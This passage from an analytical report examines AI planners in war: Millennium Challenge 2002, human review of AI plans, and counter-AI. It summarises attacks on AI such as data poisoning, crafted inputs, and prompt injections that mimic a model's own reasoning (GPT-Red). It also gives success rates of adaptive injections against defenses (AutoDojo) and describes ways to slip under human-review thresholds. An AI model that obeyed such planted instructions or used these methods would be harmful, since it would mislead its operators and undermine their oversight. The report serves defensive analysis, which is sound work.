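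Blue's staff used a precursor to AI planners called an Operational Net Assessment. This database represented the enemy as connected civilian and military systems, and was supposed to help predict how Red would react.

*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes how Red avoided Blue's technical advantages. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages. Control towers used flashing lights instead of radio to direct aircraft before takeoff. Commanders who had known each other for years worked from general orders and needed few messages. Staff who modeled Blue's attacks on Red's communications assumed that Red would switch to cell phones and satellites, which Blue could intercept. They corrected this assumption only after detailed briefings.

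On July 26, about two-thirds of the aircraft that Red planned to use in its attack flew a rehearsal over land, and Blue didn't react. Blue had issued an ultimatum that ran out the next day, so Red expected a war and decided to strike first. According to Jones, who obtained the report's release and wrote about it for the *Washington Post*, missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defenses and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within 10 minutes.

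The control group then restored the fleet by ruling that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them major warships. Van Riper says the group chose that number by asking how many ships Blue needed to continue. From July 29, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions to Red's chief of staff. Red was to leave its air-defense radars on so that Blue could destroy them, and to turn them off if Blue failed. Later, when Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, the control group had Red's troops surrender two of them.

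*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) calls the exercise corrupted, with results scripted to ensure that US forces won. General William Kernan, the officer in charge, defended it in a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), as primarily an experiment to test concepts. He said the opposing force could think freely but was "not unconstrained." The exercise used real troops and ships, some of which the services could spare only briefly because of operations elsewhere. A blog post, *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), reviews the command's replies and accepts that an event of this size needed some scripting.

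Restarting the exercise was reasonable, since thousands of people couldn't go home after 10 minutes. U.S. Joint Forces Command's later claim that it was the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date, made in its final report, is harder to defend, because for more than half of the exercise Blue wasn't facing an enemy who could make its own decisions.

The sinking of the fleet is also weaker evidence than it sounds. It happened once, in a simulation with known faults, and the fullest account comes from the winning commander. One fault stopped Blue's defenses from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when an expert removed every hit by those missiles, the change saved only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

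The exercise does show that a staff can overlook a tactic even when the clues are in its own files. Blue's database described Red's unusual way of communicating. An assessment written before the exercise noted that Red seemed to be training to make missiles from ships and aircraft reach an important US ship at almost the same time. An AI planner that read the whole database might have connected these clues with the rehearsal. Kernan admitted that people had built the assessment by hand and that the tools for predictive analysis were "not there yet."

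But an AI planner trained on the exercise's official record could learn the wrong lessons. In that record, a surprise attack sinks four minor ships, and the enemy leaves its radars on and gives up islands without a fight. Any military that trains a planner on exercises has to check which results came from the players and which from the organizers.

### Programs that met unexpected play

Early game-playing programs often did badly against unusual tactics. In 2017 OpenAI's program beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, but it then lost to players who lured the game's computer-controlled soldiers off their normal path. In January 2019 the StarCraft professional Grzegorz Komincz, who had lost 5–0 to DeepMind's AlphaStar, won a rematch against a new version. He kept flying a few units into AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around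 to chase them.

Those wins are now out of date. Later in 2019, AlphaStar reached a rank above 99.8% of active human players, and the team version of OpenAI's program won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public Dota games. The programs also learned almost entirely before a match, so unlike a current language model, they couldn't study a new trick during play and revise their approach.

In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) to deal with the problem. DARPA illustrated the aim with a chess game in which the board grows or the pieces start moving differently partway through. Researchers gave an AI system a series of similar tasks, changed something without announcing it, and measured whether the system noticed and how well it recovered.

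A team at the Palo Alto Research Center tested a planner on a standard problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart. The planner predicted the result of each action and compared the prediction with what happened. If the two differed too much, it searched for a change to its model, such as stronger gravity, that would explain the difference. It adapted very quickly to these changes. But its designers had given it a list of things that could change, and a strategic surprise may not be on such a list.

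### Unfamiliar games in 2026

AI systems became far better at unfamiliar tasks during 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a test that Chollet (2026) describes, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

When ARC Prize (2026) launched the ARC-AGI-3 test on March 25, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored 0.26%. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 did much better if it kept its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. By September, GPT-6 Astra had almost perfect results with such a setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The December results come from Faisal's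 *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | 0.26% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The developer's features also preserve its hidden reasoning and compress long records. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objects that the surrounding software produced the near-perfect score. This objection matters less for judging a planner than for comparing models, because a military would use the whole system and would have no reason to limit its memory. But two militaries using the same model with different surrounding software could differ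 greatly in how well they handle surprise.

Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The comparison group was about 500 members of the public, and the median covers only those who finished the level. In a separate setup that let it write code, Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, plus one that checked its predictions against what happened. This resembles what the SAIL-ON planner did with the pole, except that Astra worked out for itself what to model.

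AI can therefore cope with some situations outside its training, contrary to the old claim. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In ARC-AGI-3, it is clear from the start that the game is unfamiliar and that the player should experiment, while a planner facing a well-prepared enemy may misclassify what it observes as an ordinary exercise. Experimenting is also riskier in war, where a wrong move can lose a brigade rather than a few points. And an enemy can change its behavior once the planner has understood it, whereas the rules of the games stay the same.

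### What novelty costs the attacker

Preparing a surprise has drawbacks for the attacker. Britain kept losing bombers while it held back the foil strips to keep them secret, and within months of their first use the Luftwaffe was dropping its own version over England. Crews can't practice much with equipment they must hide, and a mode that nobody has used in combat may not work. Rehearsals reduce that risk but leave traces, as Red's did. An attacker therefore has to choose between a method its own troops barely know and one that the planner has had some chance to observe.

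Most unusual plans are unusual because they work less well. An enemy that avoids everything the planner is prepared for gives up the methods that usually work, so its attack may be surprising and still fail. Novelty helps only when the enemy loses less by using an unusual method than the planner's side loses by being unprepared for it.

People can also fail to recognize a new situation. Blue's officers missed what was in their own database, and Israel's analysts in 1973 kept their assumption despite months of contrary reports. A human staff may take days to agree that something has changed and more days to rewrite its plans, while an AI planner could compare every new report with its predictions and revise a thousand orders in an hour.

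An enemy can also exploit a planner that adapts quickly. AlphaStar lost partly because it reacted too strongly to a handful of units. An enemy that knew a planner would quickly adjust to any new threat could stage one in the south with a few forces and then attack in the north.

Training can expose a planner to a wider range of situations. Samvelyan describes a method called MAESTRO that repeatedly generates pairs of environments and opponents, and trains a program on those in which it falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. Samvelyan tested the resulting programs in settings absent from their training, including racing tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. A military could train its planner on simulated wars in a similar way. This training would prepare the planner best for new weapons, since a simulation can easily vary a missile's range, and least for political aims that nobody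 thought to simulate.

A military can also use its own planner to surprise an opponent. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game remembered for an AlphaGo move that the program estimated a human would play about once in 10,000 times. Two games later, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had considered about equally unlikely, and AlphaGo then played badly and lost. Today's AI systems are much more capable, and ARC Prize plans a new test for early 2027 that will measure whether AI can come up with original ideas. If it can, militaries with AI will face more surprises and recover from them sooner.

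### Measuring who adapts faster

A fair test would put an AI planner and a human staff through the same war games, with the same reports. At a random point, an independent team would secretly change a weapon, a tactic or the enemy's aims. Some games would have no change, to catch a player that sees changes where there are none. The testers would record how long each player took to notice a change, and how much more it lost than a player who had known about the change in advance. They could use each change only once per system, because afterwards it would no longer be new.

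A planner's speed in adapting to surprises means little unless evaluators also measure how quickly a rival, using its own AI, can find new ones that work. Suppose a planner needs 10 days to recover from each surprise and the enemy produces a new one every 40 days. The planner then relies on outdated assumptions for a quarter of the war. If better AI cuts recovery to two days but also lets the enemy produce a surprise every eight days, the share is still a quarter.

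## Whether keeping a human beside the machine helps

The main argument for keeping a human beside the machine is that an experienced officer might reject a plan that rests on an outdated assumption or an invented report, even if the planner rates it highly. Chess players have tried this arrangement since the 1990s and call a human and a machine deciding together a centaur.

### Centaur chess

In 1998, former world chess champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a PC during the games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov said this was because the machines prevented tactical blunders on both sides, so being better at calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

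In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mix of people and computers. Kasparov recalls that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop could beat Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. But the winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, and those of some grandmasters in the field as 1,000 points higher. A player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would normally score about one point in 300 games. The amateurs made up the difference with three computers, four chess programs and, in Kasparov's view, a better process for directing them.

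A larger comparison gives a less clear result. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a chess program from 2013 to evaluate moves played by freestyle teams and unaided computers from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams produced 42 of the 50 performances that matched the program's moves most often, but the computers' mistakes were slightly smaller on average.

By 2014 the human advantage was small. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a 30-player tournament in which centaurs, humans playing with the help of chess programs, led unaided programs by 53.5 points to 42.5 after 18 rounds. The centaurs had White, which moves first, more often. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colors they would have scored about 54%, an advantage of roughly 30 rating points. Some of that advantage may have come from comparing several programs or using more computers rather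 than from human judgment.

In a 2017 tournament, the advantage of centaurs (humans playing with programs) over unaided programs had almost disappeared. A participant called Ozymandias posted ratings in the discussion thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* (Steamhammer, 2017). Among players with at least 19 games, two unaided programs came first, at 2600 and 2594, followed by three centaurs at 2589, 2588 and 2587. About 89% of games were draws. In a later thread, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias called playing as a centaur "more a question of style than one of strength." Jef Kaan disagreed, reporting better scores as a centaur from comparing programs and choosing attacking moves on intuition. Thomas Zipproth worried that human errors such as mouse slips would start to decide the results.

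Correspondence players, who have days for each move and may also use computers, ran into the same problem. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Arno Nickel* lists a "final report" on the draw problem in correspondence chess from August 2015. Draws make the human contribution hard to measure, because if good play by both sides leads to a draw, a helpful human partner and a useless one will get nearly the same score.

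### Experiments outside chess

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. On average, the two together did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

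| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| Human better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than human alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant.

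In one set of experiments, people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone on a task where they were better than it unaided, but not on one where they were worse. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. If a planner is better than its commanders, these experiments suggest that giving a human the final say will usually make the average plan worse.

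Newer AI hasn't changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers about people working with generative AI. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the comparison with AI alone. Combinations did better when humans and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job, and most of them tested tasks unlike planning a war.

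Officers might contribute more by drafting their own course of action than by reviewing the AI planner's. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* reports that mixed groups of people and AI beat both all-human and all-AI groups at guessing a hidden word when each player could see the best earlier guess. That task is more like proposing a plan than approving one.

People may also be able to contribute more than these experiments showed, because few gave them a chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical experiment, participants did about 30 trials in one session and were never told the right answers. Only 10 papers included such feedback. When participants got both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, the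 human and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by about 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two by about 0.3.

The gain with feedback comes from 24 results and could be due to chance, and no experiment tested the effect by giving feedback to only some participants. Still, people can hardly learn when to distrust a machine if they never find out when it was wrong. Commanders seldom find out, partly because nobody sees how a rejected plan would have turned out.

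### Average results and engineered failures

Chess tournaments and most of these experiments measure average performance. Tournament players are trying to play well, and nobody chose the bird photographs to fool that particular AI. The case for a human reviewer in a headquarters rests on catching rare failures that an enemy deliberately causes. A human who turned one loss into a draw in every 1,000 chess games would raise the average score by 0.05 percentage points, too little for any tournament to detect, even though in a war that one loss could be the invasion.

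A human reviewer can make plans worse on average when nobody is manipulating them and still be worth having. Suppose an enemy has manipulated one plan in 100. Following a manipulated plan does 100 units of harm, while rejecting a sound plan does 5 because the replacement is worse. A reviewer who rejects 10% of sound plans then adds about 0.5 units of harm per plan (0.99 × 0.10 × 5). If the reviewer also catches 60% of manipulated plans, that prevents 0.6 units per plan (0.01 × 0.60 × 100), slightly more than the harm added. A reviewer who can't tell manipulated plans from sound ones rejects only 10% of the manipulated plans and prevents just 0.1 units. The two reviewers would look equally harmful in exercises where nobody manipulates the plans.

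A reviewer might also deter an attack. In the version of the two-pass game where a failed attack brings heavy losses, the attacker needed to be more than 75% sure of success. If a trick fools the planner 90% of the time and a reviewer stops one in five of those attempts, it succeeds only 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8), and the attacker does better by not attacking.

A reviewer who rejected one plan in five at random could also make the military harder to predict. But random rejections can discard good plans, and the planner could be unpredictable with less loss by choosing at random between plans it rates almost equally. Keeping a human reviewer is mainly worthwhile if they can recognize when the planner is being fooled.

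Go gives some reason for optimism, because KataGo missed a danger to a ring of stones that even amateurs could see and exploit. Experimental evidence is less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who tested people and AI together on cases unlike the AI's training data. On three difficult tasks, the teams did no better than the AI alone. The cases weren't designed to fool the AI, and the systems were much weaker than today's, but the study is directly relevant to the hope that people will help most in unfamiliar situations.

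*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a military exercise in which a person did help. An AI system watching hotel cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side door with a lowered head and a simple disguise. A sensor outside the camera system suggested that the role-player had left the building, which prompted an analyst to rewind the footage and recognize their uneven walk. A commander who sees only the planner's summary may have no such outside clue.

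### Whether a reviewer would notice

People often rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of Patriot air-defense missiles trusted the system's classifications over human observations that contradicted them, which contributed to the crews shooting down two friendly aircraft.

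Relying on the machine is often right, however. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots monitor the launch but try to "remain out of the loop." Commanders who work with a good planner could similarly learn that interfering makes things worse, and on most days they would be correct. But unlike carrier pilots, they have to worry that someone has designed the situation to fool the computer, and an enemy planning such an attack would want them to have learned not to interfere.

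Time pressure makes careful review harder. Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, compare a human reviewer to a worker wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. They expect overloaded officers to approve decisions in bundles, accept recommendations without the required checks, or change the system's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. They quote an Israeli user of Lavender, an AI system for choosing bombing targets in Gaza, who described spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

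Another Lavender user spoke of 36,000 targets waiting. Reviewing them all would take one person 200 hours at 20 seconds each, or 6,000 hours at 10 minutes each, which is 250 days of work around the clock. Hill and Gerras conclude that human approval will almost certainly fail in high-intensity warfare. Their argument is strong for targeting but much weaker for strategy, where decisions are rarely so urgent.

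More time wouldn't solve what Talbert calls the triage trap, in which the AI filters out alternatives before the commander sees them. The Patriot crews saw the contradicting evidence but gave it too little weight, whereas a commander in the triage trap never sees it. The commander could study three courses of action for a week without noticing that all three assume an attack from the north. Talbert argues that training people to be more skeptical won't fix this, and that military doctrine should require systems to show competing explanations and alternative targets even if this slows them down.

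Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Kunertova lists deskilling among the risks of delegating more work to machines, but most experiments are too short to measure it, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 results don't establish how working with AI affects skill over time. Chess suggests that decline isn't inevitable. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster at 15 in 1958, a record that stood until 1991. By 2010 players had broken the record 20 more times, which Kasparov attributes partly to training with computers. But those players still had to compete without a computer's help. Officers whose planner drafts every plan would get no such practice unless their military ran some exercises without it.

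A human reviewer also gives the enemy another person to deceive. An enemy that couldn't fool the AI planner might still send the commander using it a forged report that contradicts a sound plan, hoping the commander will reject the plan. Kunertova judges people to be the most vulnerable element, based on interviews and a workshop rather than measured failure rates.

### A second model

A military could have a second AI model check the planner's work, which would be fast enough for thousands of decisions. Chess players who teamed up with programs, known as centaurs, did something similar. Nickel describes a 2014 game in which a player missed a winning move because he trusted several programs that rated the position as a draw. His opponent saw the move because a different program, Komodo, was analyzing the position. In later tests on one computer, Stockfish found the move in three minutes,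 while Houdini took 80 minutes.

The check works only if the two models make different mistakes. The program that beat KataGo rarely beat other strong Go programs, so one of those might have detected the danger. But the altered pictures described earlier usually fooled leading commercial models, so a second image model would often have made the same mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that even models from different families may make similar errors. Two models that read the same false reports may also agree on a wrong plan, much as American analysts in 1973 repeated Israel's estimate.

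A person working beside an AI planner may help more by making different mistakes from it than by being skilled. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. A headquarters could get some of this benefit by having officers write down their own assessments before they see the planner's, since an officer who reads the planner's first may repeat its mistakes.

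Someone still has to decide what to do when two assessments differ. Always following the planner would make the second assessment pointless, but always choosing the more cautious plan would let an enemy delay any operation by fooling one of the models. Disagreement is probably most useful for identifying which plans a human should spend time reviewing.

### A veto for certain decisions

Militaries could also limit human review to decisions that are hard to undo, such as crossing a border or using a nuclear weapon. Talbert recommends slowing down these decisions and letting machines work at full speed in tasks such as missile defense. If only 20 decisions in 1,000 were hard to undo, reviewers could spend 50 times as long on each as they could if they checked all 1,000. Letting commanders veto a plan but not rewrite it would also prevent them from replacing it with a worse one, although a veto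 can be harmful if no other plan is ready.

An enemy that knew the conditions for human review could try to avoid triggering them. It might stage small threats in the north, each leading the planner to move one battalion there. No single move would be large enough to require review, but after ten moves the southern pass could be almost empty. The conditions would therefore have to cover the combined effect of many orders as well as each order separately.

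Talbert also proposes ways to keep a review from becoming a formality. One person would find the target and another would authorize the strike. The system would hide its confidence until the reviewer had recorded a judgment, which might have helped a person watching the overconfident KataGo. The reviewer would also have to explain in one sentence why the target met the criteria, and questioning a target would be as easy as approving it. These proposals are untested, and Talbert expects units under pressure to find ways around some of them.

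### A separate red team

A red team plays the enemy and looks for ways to make the planner fail. Unlike a commander reviewing a plan during a war, it can spend months on the problem before the planner is used. The researchers who found KataGo's weaknesses were in effect a red team. A separate team is important because developers who test their own planner may make the same assumptions about an enemy that are built into it, and their superiors may not welcome evidence that it doesn't work.

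A red team could give the reviewing officer feedback that war doesn't provide, though it couldn't replace the officer because it can't approve or stop an order. If one plan in 100 is manipulated, an officer who reviews 30 plans has a 74% chance of never seeing a manipulated one (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). In training, a red team could manipulate every third plan and tell the officer afterwards which ones it had altered. It could also measure how many of those the officer caught and how many sound plans they rejected. These two rates determine whether the review is worth having. But a high score would show only that the officer can spot the kinds of manipulation that the red team thought of.

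## Attacking and hardening military AI

Besides testing AI planners, militaries are developing counter-AI, or ways to deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI, and trying to harden their own systems against it. The most detailed public plan for attacking an opponent's AI comes from China, and the best measurements of how well defenses work come from companies and universities.

### The Chinese scheme

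In May 2025, a column in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, recommended attacking an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Defense One describes the methods.

| Target | Methods |
|---|---|
| Data | Junk data, corrupted examples, and coatings and emitters that make one vehicle look, or even vibrate, like another |
| Algorithms | Crafted inputs that exploit a model's weak points or send it on fruitless searches |
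| Computing power | Physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centers and links, or electromagnetic noise that ties up scarce computers |

The scheme applies China's doctrine of paralyzing an enemy's command systems to AI, but it isn't formal doctrine itself. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for AI-enabled warfare. An article in *PLA Daily* carries more weight than one in an ordinary newspaper because editors check that it fits military and party positions (*PLA Daily translation*), but it can still be one officer's proposal.

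The reported training covers only part of the scheme. Besides the decoy exercise at Zhurihe, an air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023 so that pilots had to tell them apart. None of the specific exercises that Defense One describes involved poisoning a model or deceiving planning software.

Chinese companies advertise much more. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss offers inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Tencent Cloud, Qi'anxin and RealAI sell software that tests or protects AI models, which could also teach users how to attack such models. An advertisement doesn't show that the PLA has bought a product or that the product works. The procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are better evidence of what the PLA wants. One was for a cyber defense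 platform that would lure intruders into traps, study their behavior and trace them to their source. It would protect the networks that AI depends on, not the models themselves.

### Chinese doubts about Chinese AI

Chinese experts distrust military AI for many of the same reasons that make it a promising target. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to adopting military AI, 20 of them by authors affiliated with the PLA. Some authors worried that an enemy could contaminate training data or fool neural networks with crafted inputs. Others pointed out that a military can't be sure whether an enemy is already inside its networks.

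They also worried about a shortage of realistic data. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. According to FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), China is using AI wargames and planning software to make up for that missing experience. An AI planner can't easily do this, because its training data lacks the same experience.

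*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 *PLA Daily* articles, which predicted large benefits from AI but acknowledged the risks of malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation. In April 2025 the newspaper warned that commanders could become dependent on AI. It recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers could practice overriding bad advice.

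Chinese writers also recognize the pressure to adopt AI despite its risks. An article in PLA Daily (2020) described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which no great power dares to fall behind, even though the systems may be unreliable and poisoned data can defeat them. Another article in PLA Daily (2021) predicted that data would be used to deceive machines as well as people, and advised collecting data from several sources and checking it repeatedly.

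A 2026 article in Taiwan's navy journal, *淺談中共兵棋推演變革* ("On changes in Chinese military wargaming"), proposes using polluted data and decoys against the PLA's AI wargaming and decision systems. The proposal is not Taiwanese policy, but it targets planning, while most published counter-AI work concerns sensors and targeting.

### American and NATO programs

A November 2025 Defense One article lists two research programs among the foundations of the American response. GARD, run by DARPA, studies how to make AI resistant to deception. TrojAI, run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, studies how to detect backdoors.

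DARPA's newer program, SABER, is meant to build a red team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions. According to *SABER*, researchers usually test attacks in settings far more controlled than a battlefield, and nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings. The agency therefore calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown."

SABER was still at an early stage in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February and might award more. The $3.9 million is one fifteen-thousandth of the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI and joint command and control, though it covers only one contract in one program.

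The SABER program will last about two years, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, the red team will spend nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles, then do the same with drones. The tests don't include planning software, but SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, makes a criticism that also applies to it: security work has concentrated too much on the model and too little on everything around it. Bastian told DARPA that researchers haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine attacks.

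SABER may also show how much secrecy protects an AI system. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems it attacks, so that DARPA can compare the results.

NATO's contribution so far is a study by Kunertova, working with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, that examines the same three targets as the Chinese column, plus the people who use the AI. It also considers the use of a nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics. Workshop participants discussed a hypothetical attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and thought a nuclear pulse would be politically unacceptable for NATO. The study's advice to NATO, published in March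 2026, includes keeping backup systems and hiding how sensitive AI works.

### What the defenses cost

Each of the main defenses takes something away from the military that uses it.

| Defense | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Teaches the planner to resist attacks by training it on them | Computing power, and sometimes weaker ordinary performance |
| Automated red-teaming | Uses AI to look for attacks before an enemy finds them | Computing power, and a skilled attacker that somebody could steal |
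| Tracking where data came from | Limits what unverified material can influence | Blocks some useful information |
| Several independent models | Gives one model a chance to catch another's mistake | Building and updating each one, and resolving disagreements |
| Randomized plans | Makes orders harder to predict | Sometimes selects the second-best plan |
| Secrecy | Makes it harder to build a good surrogate | Leaves fewer people to find faults |
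| Fallback procedures | Keep a headquarters working without the planner | Staff, equipment and practice |

Using several models makes a military safer only if the same trick doesn't fool all of them. Suppose a trick has a 20% chance of fooling each of three models, and the headquarters follows the majority. The trick fools at least two of them about 10% of the time if the models fail independently, but 20% of the time if they always fail together, the same as with a single model.

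Choosing at random between two plans can sacrifice little when they are almost equally good. Suppose one plan has a 60% chance of success and the other 57%, and an enemy that prepares for the chosen plan lowers its chance by 20 points. If the planner always chooses the better plan and the enemy predicts this, the chance falls to 40%. If the planner tosses a coin, the enemy prepares for the chosen plan half the time, so the average chance is 48.5%. Against an enemy that predicts nothing, the coin toss lowers the average chance by only 1.5 points.

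Secrecy is harder to evaluate because it also keeps mistakes from being found. Outsiders found KataGo's weaknesses partly because anyone could download the program. Kunertova recommends making sensitive AI a "black box" to adversaries, but warns that this shouldn't weaken accountability inside NATO. A military could let a few cleared testers see everything, but they would probably miss some faults that thousands of outsiders would find.

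Kunertova recommends fallback systems that staffs have rehearsed using. A *People's Daily* article from January 2026, summarized by Chinascope, recommends redundant communication links and mobile monitoring stations. Equipment can also be shielded, but Kunertova notes that shielding adds cost and weight and reduces endurance, which is hard to justify on cheap weapons. Fallbacks work best against obvious failures, such as an outage. A headquarters has no reason to switch to its backup if the planner keeps producing plausible plans from false data.

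Mathematical guarantees offer only limited protection. Researchers can sometimes prove that no change to an input below a certain size would change a classifier's answer. But Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this doesn't show whether the answer was right in the first place, or whether someone had already altered the input. A system could certify that a disguised truck is a tank. The proofs can also require a lot of computing power, and an attacker who sees them can use them to guide an attack. They would be difficult to apply to a strategic planner, because changing one word in a report can reverse its meaning.

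### Training attackers and defenders together

The strongest evidence that defenders can improve quickly comes from work on instructions hidden in documents. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an AI attacker against many AI defenders that were learning at the same time. The attacker could alter one thing a defender would read, such as a search result or an email, and earned a reward if the defender carried out the hidden instruction. The defender earned a reward for resisting and finishing its original task. When the defenders learned to resist one trick, the attacker had to find another.

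GPT-Red, the resulting attacker, learned to write text that resembles a model's private reasoning. The model then treats the attacker's conclusion as its own and acts on it. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test of this attack, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.6 also improved against attacks it hadn't trained on. In a separate exercise based on a public hacking competition, GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of attempts. When the researchers excluded the strongest attacks and entire types of task from training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. They still describe the problem as "far from solved."

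This kind of defense is expensive. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Few militaries could pay for that without a large AI company. A military that relies on a company's model gets the company's defenses, but it also shares the model with the company's other customers.

A 4% success rate can also be too high if an enemy can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, 17 planted documents would give the enemy about a 50% chance of at least one success. The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, since a planner that ignores one hidden instruction may ignore similar ones.

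The order of training also matters. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the exercise, GPT-Red could try an attack on GPT-5.6 and revise it, but it had not been retrained against GPT-5.6. In Go, new attackers trained against each hardened program overcame every defense.

### Letting the attacker move last

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten finished defenses against an attacker that could adapt to them. The defenses protected five AI models that handled tasks such as banking and travel bookings. The attacker was another AI, which wrote a hidden instruction and revised it over six rounds. It was told only how often the instruction worked, not which defense it faced.

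The table compares this attacker with a standard attack that never changes. The target model was GPT-4o-mini, which is now old and fairly easy to fool.

| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Adapting attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filters text) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filters text) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filters text) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

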